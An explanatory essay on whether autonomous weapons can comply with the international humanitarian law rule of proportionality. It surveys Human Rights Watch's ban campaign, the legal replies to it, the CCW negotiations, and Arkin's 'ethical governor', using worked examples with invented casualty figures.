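# Autonomous weapons, human supervision and the proportionality rule: the case for and against a ban

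## What the proportionality rule asks, and where a human can stand

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, allows an army to strike a lawful military target even when it expects civilians nearby to die, so long as the expected harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage it anticipates. Lawyers call this limit the proportionality rule. Usually a commander, pilot or gunner has applied it with a particular target in mind. An autonomous weapon selects and strikes targets by itself after a person activates it, and that person may not know what it will hit. Since 2013 governments, lawyers and campaigners have argued at the United Nations over whether armed forces can use such weapons within the rule, and whether states should ban them.

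### The rule and its neighbours

The treaty text of the proportionality rule is in Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I of 1977, a supplement to the Geneva Conventions of 1949. It prohibits an attack that may be expected to kill or injure civilians, or damage civilian objects, to a degree "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Under Article 57, those who plan or decide upon an attack must refrain from launching one that fails this test, and the attacking side must cancel or suspend an attack if the failure becomes apparent only later.

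The rule also binds states that never joined the Protocol, such as the United States, as customary law. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2005), in *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, part of a study for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), found that state practice had established it for both wars between states and civil wars. When the Protocol was drafted, France voted against Article 51, objecting that its complexity would hamper defence against an invader, though it entered no reservation to the article when it later ratified. Several other states worried that a rule tolerating some civilian deaths would endanger civilians, but they proposed no alternative.

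Proportionality is easy to confuse with distinction, the rule that governs the choice of target. Under distinction, attackers must tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and aim only at combatants and military objectives. A tank is a military objective by nature, but a hotel becomes one only in certain circumstances, such as while troops are sleeping in it. Proportionality applies once a target has passed that test. Aiming at a bus full of civilians violates distinction, however large the military gain. A strike on a tank beside the bus satisfies distinction, but may still be unlawful under proportionality because of the harm expected to the civilians.

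The other related rule is the duty to take precautions in attack. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that minimise incidental harm (the harm to civilians and civilian objects that comes with a strike on a lawful target), and give warning where circumstances permit. This duty is separate from the proportionality rule, so a strike whose expected harm is not excessive still breaks the law if the attacker could feasibly have achieved the same result with less harm.

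### Judging without hindsight

The words "expected" and "anticipated" mean that an attack is judged by what the attacker knew, or should have known, when deciding whether to launch it. In its Galić judgment, the ICTY, the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, based the test on what a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's circumstances would have expected, making reasonable use of the information available. The actual outcome therefore does not make an attack unlawful if the harm was worse than anyone could have foreseen, or make a reckless attack lawful if the street happened to be empty.

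Military lawyers more often speak of a reasonable military commander. The phrase comes from a committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the tribunal's prosecutor. The committee conceded that commanders with different training, combat experience and national histories might disagree in close cases, but thought that many would agree where the harm was clearly disproportionate. *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*, Gisel's record of a 2016 meeting of about twenty military, academic and government experts, reports that some participants had put the same hypothetical strike to different armed forces and received radically different answers. The published military manuals are little help because their examples are mostly obvious. Bombarding a village because of a single sniper is disproportionate, for instance, while bombing an ammunition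 dump with a farmer ploughing beside it is not. One participant described a strike expected to kill the leader of Islamic State, two junior commanders and some 15 civilians, and saw no clear answer as to whether it would be proportionate.

Most of the experts found that acceptable. They thought commanders shared an understanding of the outer limit of what is reasonable and needed some latitude within it. An autonomous weapon would not have to reproduce one correct answer, since there often isn't one. But for the hard cases, there is also no agreed set of answers to test it against.

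### Three tasks inside one judgment

Zając (2023), a philosopher who defends the use of autonomous weapons under certain conditions, divides the proportionality judgment into estimating the incidental harm, assessing the military advantage, and deciding whether the harm is excessive. This division follows earlier legal writing.

Estimating harm is mostly prediction. Analysts use the munition, the aiming point, the time of day and the surrounding buildings to forecast how many people the blast is likely to kill or hurt. Armed forces already use software for this, and Zając describes what it does as "physics, not ethics". According to Chatham House (2018), what goes into the estimate depends on whether the attack will cause the harm and whether that harm could be expected. If a bomb cuts the power to a hospital, patients may die days later and streets away, and the ICRC counts such effects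 as long as they are reasonably foreseeable. Zając would handle them by loading a database of power plants, hospitals and similar sites into the weapon. That is plausible for buildings, whose locations rarely change, but the database wouldn't show where people are. Estimating harm also involves some value judgments. The experts in Gisel's record gave every civilian life the same weight in law, but they ranked a school above a shop and a house above a garage, a ranking that sensors can't provide.

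Military advantage is harder to classify. It rests on facts about the enemy, but its size depends on the attacker's own plan and on how the fighting will develop. Zając gives the example of a single tank, which matters little until it blocks the road chosen for a major offensive. The law requires the advantage to be concrete and direct, which excludes speculative gains. The scale is still disputed, because several states insist on measuring the advantage from an attack "as a whole" rather than from its separate parts. Zając maintains that advantage is simpler to assess far down the chain of command. A tank crew or a platoon can rarely trace how one shot will affect the campaign, and its gains are enemy equipment destroyed, enemy soldiers put out of action and ground taken, all of which can be counted. Assessing advantage is therefore a military forecast that includes a value judgment, and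 that judgment plays a larger part at higher levels of command.

Whether the harm is excessive is a value judgment. The committee on the NATO bombing wrote of comparing "unlike quantities and values", and there is no common unit for civilian deaths and captured ground. Some armed forces use a matrix that ranks harm and advantage as low, medium or high and immediately rules out a strike with high harm and low advantage. The experts thought such tools could support a commander's decision but not replace it. The philosopher Thomas Hurka, whom Zając quotes, suggests that an army should trade its own soldiers' lives against those of enemy civilians at roughly one to one. Applying this ratio is arithmetic, but choosing it is a moral decision, and it works only where the advantage consists of soldiers' lives saved.

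### One strike with a pilot

In a hypothetical example, an air force wants to bomb a rocket launcher beside a village road in the early afternoon. The launcher is a military objective by nature, so the attack satisfies the rule of distinction once the staff have verified that the target is a rocket launcher.

Two houses stand near the launcher. Four people live in the nearer one. Analysts estimate that each has a 0.5 chance of being at home, and that a large bomb would have a 0.5 chance of killing or seriously injuring each person inside. The expected number of casualties there is 4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1. Five people live in the farther house, each with a 0.4 chance of being at home and a 0.1 chance of being killed or seriously injured if they are, which adds 5 × 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.2. The large bomb would therefore cause an estimated 1.2 casualties, as an average over many such strikes. A smaller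 bomb would also destroy the launcher, but it would reduce the risk to each person inside the nearer house to 0.1 and spare the farther house, for a total of 0.2 expected casualties. Under the duty of precaution, the air force must use the smaller bomb if it is available, and this duty applies before the question of whether the expected harm is excessive.

The staff then assess the military advantage of the strike. The launcher has been shelling a river crossing that a brigade is to use the next morning, and they believe about ten soldiers would die if it were left in place. The advantage would be much smaller if the brigade had already crossed elsewhere. The commander weighs 0.2 expected casualties and a damaged house against the safety of the crossing, finds the harm not excessive, and orders the strike, a decision few would dispute.

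When the pilot arrives, thirty people are queuing at a water truck that has stopped next to the launcher. If each now runs a 0.4 risk, the estimate rises by 12, to 12.2. The target and the advantage are the same, but the earlier decision no longer covers the attack. Gisel's experts considered the case of a pilot who finds more civilians than planned for, and concluded that somebody must reassess proportionality. Here the pilot should at least wait for the queue to disperse. If there had been five people instead of thirty, the estimate would have been 2.2, and reasonable commanders might have disagreed about whether the attack was proportionate.

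Human control over an ordinary strike is frequently more limited than the pilot example suggests. As the same experts pointed out, pilots today often do not see the target and release bombs at coordinates programmed beforehand. Soldiers under fire may have no chance to look for civilians. A fair comparison with autonomous weapons has to start from this limited control.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

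Most participants in the debate define an autonomous weapon by what it does. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper of October 2025, applies the term to weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention after activation. The US Department of Defense adopted nearly the same wording in 2012. Some governments define the term differently. British doctrine in 2017 reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand higher-level intent. Winter objected in *Autonomous Weapons in Humanitarian Law* that this left room to develop quite independent weapons under another name. The UN text of 2026 has its own definition.

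Under the functional definition, an autonomous weapon is one that strikes when its sensor detects something matching a target profile, a generalized pattern such as a radar signal, a heat signature or the shape of a vehicle. It does not need artificial intelligence, and a landmine is a crude example. The definition excludes a drone that steers itself but fires only on a person's order. It also excludes decision support systems, software that recommends targets or estimates harm while a person orders the strike.

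The legal difficulty comes from how the weapon works. The commander in the village knew which launcher the bomb would hit, and roughly when. Someone who sends an autonomous weapon to hunt for launchers across a district for six hours knows the target profile, the area and the time limit. They learn only afterwards, if at all, which launcher triggered the strike and who was standing next to it.

### Where a person can act

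People can still shape what such a weapon does, starting years before any battle, when engineers write its target profile and decide what it will ignore. Article 36 of the Protocol then requires states to determine whether using a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, noted that relatively few states were known to conduct such reviews regularly. Reviewers can examine how reliably the sensors distinguish a launcher from a lorry, but they cannot determine in peacetime the military advantage of destroying a launcher at a particular moment in a battle.

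Once activated, the weapon can strike without further human action. The commander who activates it chooses the place, the duration and the number of strikes to allow, with knowledge of the campaign that no engineer had. The ICRC holds that each attack legally begins at activation, since no human assessment need occur afterwards. It therefore sets a demanding test, under which every strike the weapon might make must be lawful, but it acknowledges that states disagree about when an attack starts.

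A person may also approve each strike, which specialists call having a human "in the loop". The operator sees a proposed target and the weapon does not strike without an order, so the operator can do all three tasks with current information, provided there is time and the information is good. A weapon used this way is not autonomous in the sense defined above. Requiring approval for every strike therefore amounts to prohibiting autonomous use, even if the hardware stays the same.

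When a human is "on the loop", the weapon strikes unless the supervisor stops it. The weapon is still autonomous, but the supervisor's veto helps fulfil the duty to cancel or suspend an attack that has become unlawful. To use the veto effectively, the supervisor needs a view of the target area, a working link to the weapon and enough time to react, any of which may be missing. Boulanin and colleagues note that autonomy allows weapons to react fast and to operate where communications have failed, and both make supervision harder. The ICRC responds that speed does not excuse a lack of supervision. If another available weapon would let a person step in and so reduce the harm to civilians, the duty of precaution may require the commander to use it.

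In 2019 states agreed on a principle that is relevant to all of these points: humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. They agreed on it under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty within which they negotiate on autonomous weapons by consensus, through a body called the Group of Governmental Experts. The principle does not specify which decisions a person has to make personally, or when.

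### The two positions

Supporters of a ban argue that nobody can program the judgments proportionality requires, because military advantage changes during a battle, "excessive" has no formula, and a target profile cannot capture the circumstances that would make a conscientious soldier hold fire. They also argue that a person activating the weapon has too little information to make the judgment without knowing what it will strike, when, and who will be nearby. Many object on moral grounds too, saying that a decision to kill should be made by someone who is capable of compassion and answerable for the decision. Most want meaningful human control over every use of force, and because states interpret the existing law so differently, they want a treaty that sets the limits.

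Defenders of the compliance position reply that the law concerns what happens to civilians, and that the human involvement needed to comply depends on the weapon and the setting. At sea, far from any civilian, there may be no incidental harm to weigh. Zając proposes three ways to comply: confine the weapons to places without civilians; have commanders make the full judgment before a specific planned strike; or, in conventional battles of attrition, let people attach a "price tag" to each type of enemy equipment, a ceiling on the incidental harm that destroying it can justify. Winter goes further, suggesting that programmers could build on Jeremy Bentham's methods for weighing pleasure against pain, and that states could hold machines to a stricter standard than the law now sets for soldiers. Some governments add that machines do not tire or panic. The Geneva drafts use the phrase "context-appropriate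 human judgement and control", which allows the form of human involvement to vary.

This disagreement is partly about facts. Zając believes that judgments of military advantage and excessive harm can sometimes remain valid for hours or even days, while the ICRC sees a significant risk that changing circumstances will invalidate them between activation and strike, especially in cities. Evidence about particular weapons in particular places can narrow this disagreement. The two sides also disagree about the law's purpose. As Boulanin and colleagues describe it, some states think IHL is concerned only with effects, so any mix of people and machines is acceptable if the results are lawful, while others hold that it also requires humans to make the judgments. Better sensors could satisfy the first group but would not change the second group's position.

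Supporters of a ban also differ on what it should cover. The coalition of non-governmental organizations that set off the debate wanted a new CCW protocol against developing or using any lethal autonomous weapons. Others would prohibit only those without meaningful human control. The ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to strike people directly. It would allow the rest under limits on targets, area, duration and the presence of civilians. A government could accept these rules and keep the automatic guns that defend its warships against missiles. Zając's first way of complying, keeping the weapons away from civilians, is also one of the ICRC's limits.

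## Human Rights Watch's call for a ban and the lawyers who answered it

In November 2012 the advocacy organisation Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic asked states to ban the development, production and use of "fully autonomous weapons". Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) was the first major civil-society report on the subject, and lawyers still argue with it. The organisation said no such weapon existed yet. The ban was to cover weapons that could use lethal force without human input or supervision, and supervised weapons whose supervisor had no real chance to step in, for example because there was too little time to override the computer or because one operator had to watch dozens of aircraft. Human Rights Watch left the exact line between acceptable and unacceptable autonomy to further study.

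### The argument from proportionality

Human Rights Watch argued that a small change in the facts can make a lawful strike unlawful, and quoted the US Air Force, which calls proportionality "an inherently subjective determination" to resolve case by case. Battle can produce an unlimited number of situations, so engineers cannot program a response to each in advance, and the weapon would have to interpret them as they arose. Some experts expected it to do this badly, because software works from an incomplete picture of its surroundings (the "frame problem"). The legal test also relies on human judgment. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol describes it as a question of "common sense and good faith for military commanders", and the courts' benchmark is a reasonable person. Human Rights Watch concluded that nobody could program a robot to duplicate the psychological processes behind such a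 judgment, so a fully autonomous weapon could not obey the rule.

Its example was an autonomous aircraft that finds an enemy leader in a city. Cars come and go and a school bus may drive into view, so the expected harm to civilians keeps changing. The military advantage also varies, because some leaders matter more than others and a leader's importance may change during the war.

Nobody in this debate seriously disputes the premise about context. The premise about programming is true but proves less than it seems to, because a weapon does not need a response to every situation if it holds fire in unfamiliar ones. However, it must then detect that a situation is unfamiliar, and it may register a water truck with a queue beside it as just another vehicle. The larger gap in Human Rights Watch's argument is its mostly undefended assumption that the weapon itself must make the whole judgment at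 the moment of the strike. If a person can make the value judgment earlier and leave only measurement and arithmetic for later, an army might lawfully use a machine that cannot reason like a commander.

### Today's machines and all possible machines

The 2012 case mixed the claim that existing and foreseeable machines could not weigh harm against advantage with the stronger claim that no machine ever could, because it would always lack certain human qualities.

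Human Rights Watch considered two proposed ways round the problem. One was software built to do the weighing, such as the roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor". The other was "strong AI", meaning machines with a general human capacity for abstract thought and problem solving. Human Rights Watch objected that scientists disputed whether anyone could build strong AI, that armies would probably field autonomous weapons before anyone knew the answer, and that even a machine that could reason would be unable to understand people or show mercy.

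The first reply relied on the state of the technology in 2012, when Human Rights Watch could quote a description of strong AI as "still unattainable". AI has advanced too far since then for that evidence to support a forecast. The second reply, about armies moving too early, still has force because it does not depend on what machines may eventually do. The third reply is not about proportionality. The rule does not require mercy, and Human Rights Watch wrote that qualities such as mercy were needed for choices "beyond the proportionality test".

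Thirteen years later Human Rights Watch was more guarded in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), written with the same clinic. It accepted that autonomous weapons would get better at processing complex information, but still thought it unlikely that anyone could design them to weigh civilian harm against military advantage in unanticipated situations. It also thought it "implausible" that they could ever carry out the tasks that protecting the right to life demands, in peace or war, because those tasks, it argued, involve distinctively human judgement.

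Depending on how one reads that reason, "never" is either a prediction or a moral position. In its discussion of policing, Human Rights Watch used a definition of judgment as the ability to make considered decisions or reach reasonable conclusions from the available information. One could test a machine for that ability, and nothing in the argument shows that every future machine must fail. The organisation then added that judgment requires human reason and reflection. If so, machines fail by definition, however good their answers, and the claim is about who ought to judge rather than about technology.

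### Setting the limit before launch

Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, two military law specialists at the US Naval War College, published the best-known legal reply, *Out of the Loop* (2013), within a year. They conceded that machines were unlikely to be able to make robust assessments of military advantage on their own any time soon, but argued that machines would not have to.

US forces already had a standard procedure for forecasting casualties, the collateral damage estimate methodology. Schmitt and Thurnher saw "no question" that an autonomous weapon could run a similar analysis. They added that such an estimate never determines whether a strike is proportionate. American forces use it to decide how senior the approving officer must be, and that officer then weighs the expected harm against the military advantage.

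Their confidence in the calculation is justified, but they have less reason to be confident in the information it uses. Before a planned strike, analysts study a particular building and its residents, whereas a weapon that finds its own target has only its sensor data and the information already in its database.

To account for military advantage, Schmitt and Thurnher proposed that a commander decide in advance how much incidental harm destroying a tank could justify. The weapon would hold fire whenever its estimate of the harm exceeded that ceiling. They suggested that one civilian per tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. Because the value of a tank varies so much, they required the ceiling to be either very conservative or adjustable. Operators might change it before launch or by radio during the mission. Programmers might also write rules that raise it when the weapon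 detects a concentration of tanks, or vary it according to whether a tank is heading towards the front or away from it. If destroying a tank did not justify any civilian deaths at that stage of the war, the commander would not use a weapon with a fixed ceiling. Zając's "price tag" is a later version of the same idea.

In the example of the rocket launcher beside the village road, suppose the commander sets a ceiling of one expected casualty. The weapon strikes at the original estimate of 0.2 with the smaller bomb. It holds fire when thirty people queue at the water truck (12.2 expected casualties), provided its sensors detect them, and in the doubtful case of five people (2.2). A cautious ceiling therefore works quite well when civilians arrive, the change that troubled Human Rights Watch most, but badly when the military advantage changes. If the brigade crosses the river elsewhere, destroying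 the launcher brings much less advantage, but the ceiling is still one. The weapon would then carry out a strike with 0.9 expected casualties that a well-informed commander might refuse.

Schmitt and Thurnher acknowledged this problem, writing that the longer it has been since a person last set the values, the greater the risk of results the commander did not anticipate, and the less reasonable the decision to use the weapon generally becomes. Studies of how civilians move around an area go out of date, and a person may be unable to change the values after launch if the weapon is under water or the enemy jams communications. Schmitt and Thurnher's defence is therefore strongest for short missions in stable conditions, and it weakens the longer the weapon searches.

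They also argued that a ban was not needed to stop unlawful uses. A commander who sends an imprecise weapon into a city, where excessive harm is reasonably likely, already breaks the proportionality rule. The duty of precaution also forbids using an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one would cause less harm without lowering the chance of success or putting its operator at significant risk. They believed a ban would remove autonomous weapons even where they were the less harmful choice. A contributor to the law blog Lawfare similarly warned that a ban could erode the rules of distinction and proportionality.

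All of this is good law, but it relies almost entirely on one decision by the commander. Schmitt and Thurnher themselves acknowledged that the legal review of a new weapon generally leaves proportionality out. So lawyers generally don't check it before a war, and during the war the commander has the wide margin that "reasonableness" allows. The existing rules forbid excessive harm but set no specific limit on how long a weapon may search or over how large an area. The lack of such limits gives Human Rights Watch a better argument for new law than anything it wrote about the psychology of robots.

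### The commander as the benchmark

Ten years later, Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer at the University of Copenhagen who advises the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, challenged the case for a ban on different grounds. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, he agreed that in some environments machines would struggle to assess military advantage and decide what harm is excessive. He also doubted Winter's proposal to convert both harm and advantage into lives lost or saved. But he saw no reason to believe that soldiers do any better. For example, a cruise missile may fly for up to fifteen minutes after launch, while civilians come and go around its target.

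Heller's main complaint was that critics compare machines with an idealised person who sees accurately, reasons calmly and acts on the conclusion. Human Rights Watch had imagined a mother running after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. In this example, a person would recognise her fear and the children's game, whereas a weapon might detect only two armed figures and someone running. Heller conceded that if the guns look real and the mother shouts nothing clear, a human is better placed to understand the scene. But he argued that a more realistic soldier, a recruit who has not slept for thirty-six hours, has recently seen a friend killed and meets fifteen-year-old boys in the middle of a firefight, may well shoot. The example concerns distinction rather than proportionality, but the same tired soldier would have to apply both rules.

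The evidence for human error is substantial. In one experiment that Heller describes, trained naval officers used radar, flight schedules and radio messages to judge how threatening an approaching aircraft was in six eighteen-minute simulations. They gave too much weight to evidence that supported their conclusion and ignored how reliable their sources were. The experienced officers were as biased as the trainees. Warning people about such biases does not consistently reduce them.

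None of this evidence measures proportionality judgments or the performance of machines. The officers were identifying threats, and their poor results do not show that a weapon would weigh civilian harm well. Heller's claim that it is "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons comply better than soldiers is a forecast, as is his opponents' claim that the weapons never will. The exhausted recruit is also a poor stand-in for a commander and staff who plan a strike hours ahead. And Heller is too quick with some of the hard cases. He writes that only massive incidental harm would be excessive for a target as valuable as Osama bin Laden, and concludes that a machine would have no difficulty. Yet the expert who raised the similar case of the Islamic State leader in 2016 found no clear answer.

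Heller was equally sceptical of the remedy most ban advocates prefer, meaningful human control. People who watch machines tend to accept their output without enough checking, which psychologists call automation bias, but warning them that the machine is fallible can make them trust it too little. Their attention also lapses during long watches, and nobody can follow a swarm. Heller instead recommended "meaningful human certification", a term from the engineer M.L. Cummings. People would choose a lawful target or class of targets beforehand and confirm that the weapon can carry out the mission at least as well as soldiers could. They would do this away from the fighting, with time to think.

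People who judge proportionality when they certify a weapon would have less information than those who judge it at the time of an attack. Someone certifying a weapon on Monday may be calm and unbiased but still not know what military value a launcher will have on Thursday. Deciding earlier replaces errors from stress or bias with errors from missing information, and which are worse depends on how fast the situation changes.

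In its 2025 report, Human Rights Watch accepted that soldiers and police officers violate rights, "sometimes egregiously". It replied that people can and do respect the rights of others every day, and can understand and face the consequences when they fail, whereas many of a machine's defects are intrinsic. This is a serious moral point, but it does not answer the objection that autonomous weapons might kill fewer civilians.

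Human Rights Watch has a better reply on control. Heller took his definition from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaigning group of roboticists and other academics, which wanted a person to have full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate and the means to abort. The components of control that Human Rights Watch listed in 2025 include the operator's understanding of the system and limits that a person can set before activation, such as those on area, duration and types of target. The objection that supervisors get bored or overloaded does not apply to limits set in advance, such as a two-hour time limit.

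### Whether the law requires a person to judge

Another argument for a ban is based on the wording of Article 57, which addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". According to this argument, a weapon cannot be one of "those", so a person has to make the judgment regardless of what machines can do.

The ICRC reads the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions as requiring context-specific judgements from the people who plan, decide upon and carry out attacks. It holds that any AI used in an attack, whether in the weapon or in software that advises a commander, must be designed and used so that those people can make these judgements. On this reading, even a machine that always gave the right answer would not satisfy the law if no person had made the judgement.

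Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, reached the opposite conclusion. Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, argued that Article 57 requires someone or something to complete an analysis, and that machines may one day do this as well as people or better. He found no existing requirement of human judgment in selecting and attacking targets. He argued that states in the CCW have never acknowledged such a requirement, and that their views differ too widely for anyone to claim that the law already prohibits weapons that operate without human judgment. He also cited the Japanese scholar Masahiro Kurosaki, who sees the human-centred approach as merely a product of the law's history.

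The wording supports the ICRC's view that people must bear the duty. The drafters of 1977 can only have had people in mind, and in 2019 states agreed that accountability cannot pass to machines. But those who bear the duty need not carry out every step themselves. Commanders already rely on staff officers and software to estimate harm. The duty to cancel or suspend an attack, the part of Article 57 that matters most after launch, does not specify who must act. So the text supports requiring whoever decides on an attack to be able to judge whether its expected harm is excessive, but it does not show that a person must look at each target before the weapon strikes.

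Jensen's inference from the disagreement among states also has limits, because disagreement does not settle what the words of a treaty mean for the states that joined it. Disagreement is a good reason to doubt that a customary rule exists, since custom grows out of what states do and accept as law.

Defenders of autonomous weapons disagree about whether humans must make the judgments the law requires. Schmitt and Thurnher insisted that humans would still make these subjective determinations when they program the weapon and order it into battle. Heller likewise held that a weapon decides nothing, since it only executes targeting rules that people gave it. Both arguments keep human judgment but move it earlier, so all three writers disagree with the ICRC mainly about when a human must judge and with what information. Jensen would give up human judgment once machines can do the analysis. A government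 that relies on Schmitt and Thurnher or on Heller has to show that its commander knew enough at launch to judge the attacks that followed, while one that relies on Jensen might need to show only that the weapon worked.

### Conscience and accountability

Human Rights Watch also cited the Martens clause and public opinion in support of a ban. The 1899 clause keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases no treaty covers. Many people find the idea of machines that kill unsupervised shocking, and in a survey that Arkin helped to run, more than half the participants rejected lethal robots in both open warfare and covert operations. Arkin cautioned that the figures were only descriptive, and the organisation admitted that such evidence creates no binding law. Schmitt and Thurnher replied that the clause fills gaps in treaty law,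 and that few gaps remain in the law on weapons. The clause gives states a reason to write a new rule, but it is weak evidence that existing law already bans these weapons.

Human Rights Watch's other argument for a ban was that it would be hard to hold anyone accountable for an unlawful killing by an autonomous weapon. It considered each party a court might blame. A commander is liable for subordinates' crimes only if he knew or should have known of them, and he might be unable to foresee what the weapon would do. A programmer would be liable only if he had intended the crime. Victims of war can hardly sue a foreign manufacturer, and punishing the robot would satisfy no one. The organisation later published a 38-page report on accountability alone, listed in its *Reviewing the Record* (2019).

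Schmitt and Thurnher answered that a person always programs the weapon and a person launches it. An operator who sends a weapon that cannot tell civilians from combatants into an area where the two mix commits the war crime of indiscriminate attack, as does the superior who orders it. Human Rights Watch had already granted that reckless commanders would be liable. That leaves the careful commander whose well-tested weapon does something nobody could have foreseen. The law judges human attackers without hindsight too, so deaths for which no one is to blame already occur, but they could become more common. Human Rights Watch pointed out in 2025 that operators may be unable to understand how AI reaches its results. This would make it harder for a court to find that an operator should have known what the weapon would do. A rule that weapons must be predictable and explainable would address that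 problem directly.

### What Human Rights Watch now wants prohibited

Human Rights Watch has changed its demand since its first report in 2012. *The Need for New Law to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013) still sought a ban on all fully autonomous weapons, which it described as weapons that fire "without meaningful human intervention". The treaty that Human Rights Watch outlined in 2025 would cover all autonomous weapons, in policing as well as war, but prohibit only those that by their nature operate without meaningful human control and those that target people. It would oblige states to maintain such control over every use of force. Other autonomous weapons would remain lawful under rules that keep a person in control.

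The proportionality argument still supports a ban on weapons without human control. It no longer depends on the claim that machines can never weigh civilian harm against military advantage. It is enough that today's machines cannot reliably make that judgment, and that the person who activates some weapons knows too little about what they will strike to make it instead. Schmitt and Thurnher conceded the first point in 2013, and Heller largely conceded it ten years later. How many weapons the argument covers depends on how much knowledge a treaty would require of the person activating them.

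Proportionality counts harm to civilians and gives no weight to the lives of enemy soldiers, so it cannot explain why an autonomous weapon may attack tanks but not infantry. Human Rights Watch defends the ban on targeting people by appealing to human dignity, since a target profile reduces a person to weight, heat or sound, and to the risk that biased data will lead to discrimination. The difficulty of telling fighters from civilians by their behaviour also supports the ban.

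In January 2026 Human Rights Watch told the Group of Governmental Experts that the first five paragraphs of prohibitions in the group's draft largely repeated existing law. It asked the group to name both of the prohibitions that Human Rights Watch advocates. It would accept "context-appropriate human judgment and control" in place of its preferred phrase, saying that the exact term mattered less than a clear statement that weapons without such control are forbidden. It also wanted the group to restore a deleted passage under which states would ensure that a weapon's effects are adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for its use.

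The experts finished their text at their final session. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), published that September, found that the final report did not fully reflect the progress made, but called it a sufficient foundation for treaty negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), published on 12 November, days before the CCW's Review Conference, warned that failure to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement issued on 18 November during the conference, also urged states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

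Schmitt and Thurnher had predicted in 2013 that calls for a ban were unlikely to win much support from states. Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported a binding treaty, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a notice from Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that Human Rights Watch helped to found. A state can favour binding rules without supporting the ban proposed in 2012 or either of the two prohibitions that Human Rights Watch now seeks.

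## Arkin's ethical governor: software that weighs harm against advantage

The "ethical governor" that Human Rights Watch doubted in 2012 already existed as a prototype. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, had built it with colleagues, using funding from the US Army Research Office. Arkin hoped that robots would one day harm fewer civilians than soldiers do, partly because a robot does not need to defend itself and can be programmed to protect civilians even if this leads to its own destruction. The prototype shows in detail how a weapon could apply the kind of ceiling on civilian harm that Schmitt and Thurnher later proposed.

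### From a proposed shot to permission

The governor checks each action the robot's control software proposes before the hardware carries it out. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, named it after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. When the control software proposes to fire, the governor receives the proposal, sensor data, intelligence from a military network, and a set of rules. The sensor software labels each possible target, for example as a combatant or a non-combatant, and scores how certain the label is. If the certainty is below a threshold that people set before the mission, the robot may not fire, though it can manoeuvre for a better look.

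Some of the rules are prohibitions, which come from the law of war or from the orders for the mission. Others are obligations, which come only from the orders and specify what the robot must attack. Programmers write each rule as a logical statement. One prohibition applies if the robot has identified the target and it is close to a cultural landmark. The governor checks the prohibitions first, and a single violation blocks the shot. It then checks for an obligation that covers the target. The robot holds fire if there is none, so programmers do not have to foresee every situation.

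The proportionality calculation comes last. The governor takes the weapon most likely to destroy the target and tries every release position from which it would succeed. It discards positions that break a prohibition, such as those where the blast would reach a hospital. For the others, it estimates what Arkin and colleagues called "carnage", which combines damage to buildings with casualties among civilians, enemy fighters and friendly troops. This is broader than the harm considered under the legal rule. The governor keeps the position with the least carnage and checks whether the target is important enough to justify it. If not, it repeats the search with the next most effective weapon. If no weapon passes, it blocks the shot.

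That check uses a table. Someone ranks the target's "military necessity" from 1 to 5, and the table gives the highest acceptable level of collateral damage: none for rank 1, low for rank 2, medium for ranks 3 and 4, and high for rank 5. Arkin and colleagues called these values purely hypothetical, but the design has problems that better values would not fix. The table does not state how many deaths count as "low". As Zając objects, such a grid only moves the vagueness of "excessive" into words like "medium". The top rank also has no upper limit, whereas in law harm to civilians can be excessive however important the target is.

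### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an armed drone finds a rocket launcher in a small town. The commander has set a limit of one expected civilian casualty for destroying a launcher. All the figures are invented, and each weapon's figures are for its best release position.

| Weapon | Chance of destroying the launcher | Expected civilian casualties |
|---|---|---|
| Large bomb | 0.95 | 1.8 |
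| Small bomb | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| Light missile | 0.80 | 0.1 |

The governor starts with the large bomb because it is the most effective. The bomb's expected harm of 1.8 is above the cap, so the governor rejects it and tries the small bomb. The small bomb's expected harm is 0.8, which is within the cap, so the drone drops it.

All of this is arithmetic, which a computer can do faster and more consistently than a person. Choosing the cap, however, is a moral judgment. With a cap of 2, the same program would drop the large bomb. With a cap of 0.5, it would fire the light missile, and with a cap of 0.05, it would not fire at all. The calculation can't show which cap is right, so someone has to decide how many civilian casualties a launcher is worth.

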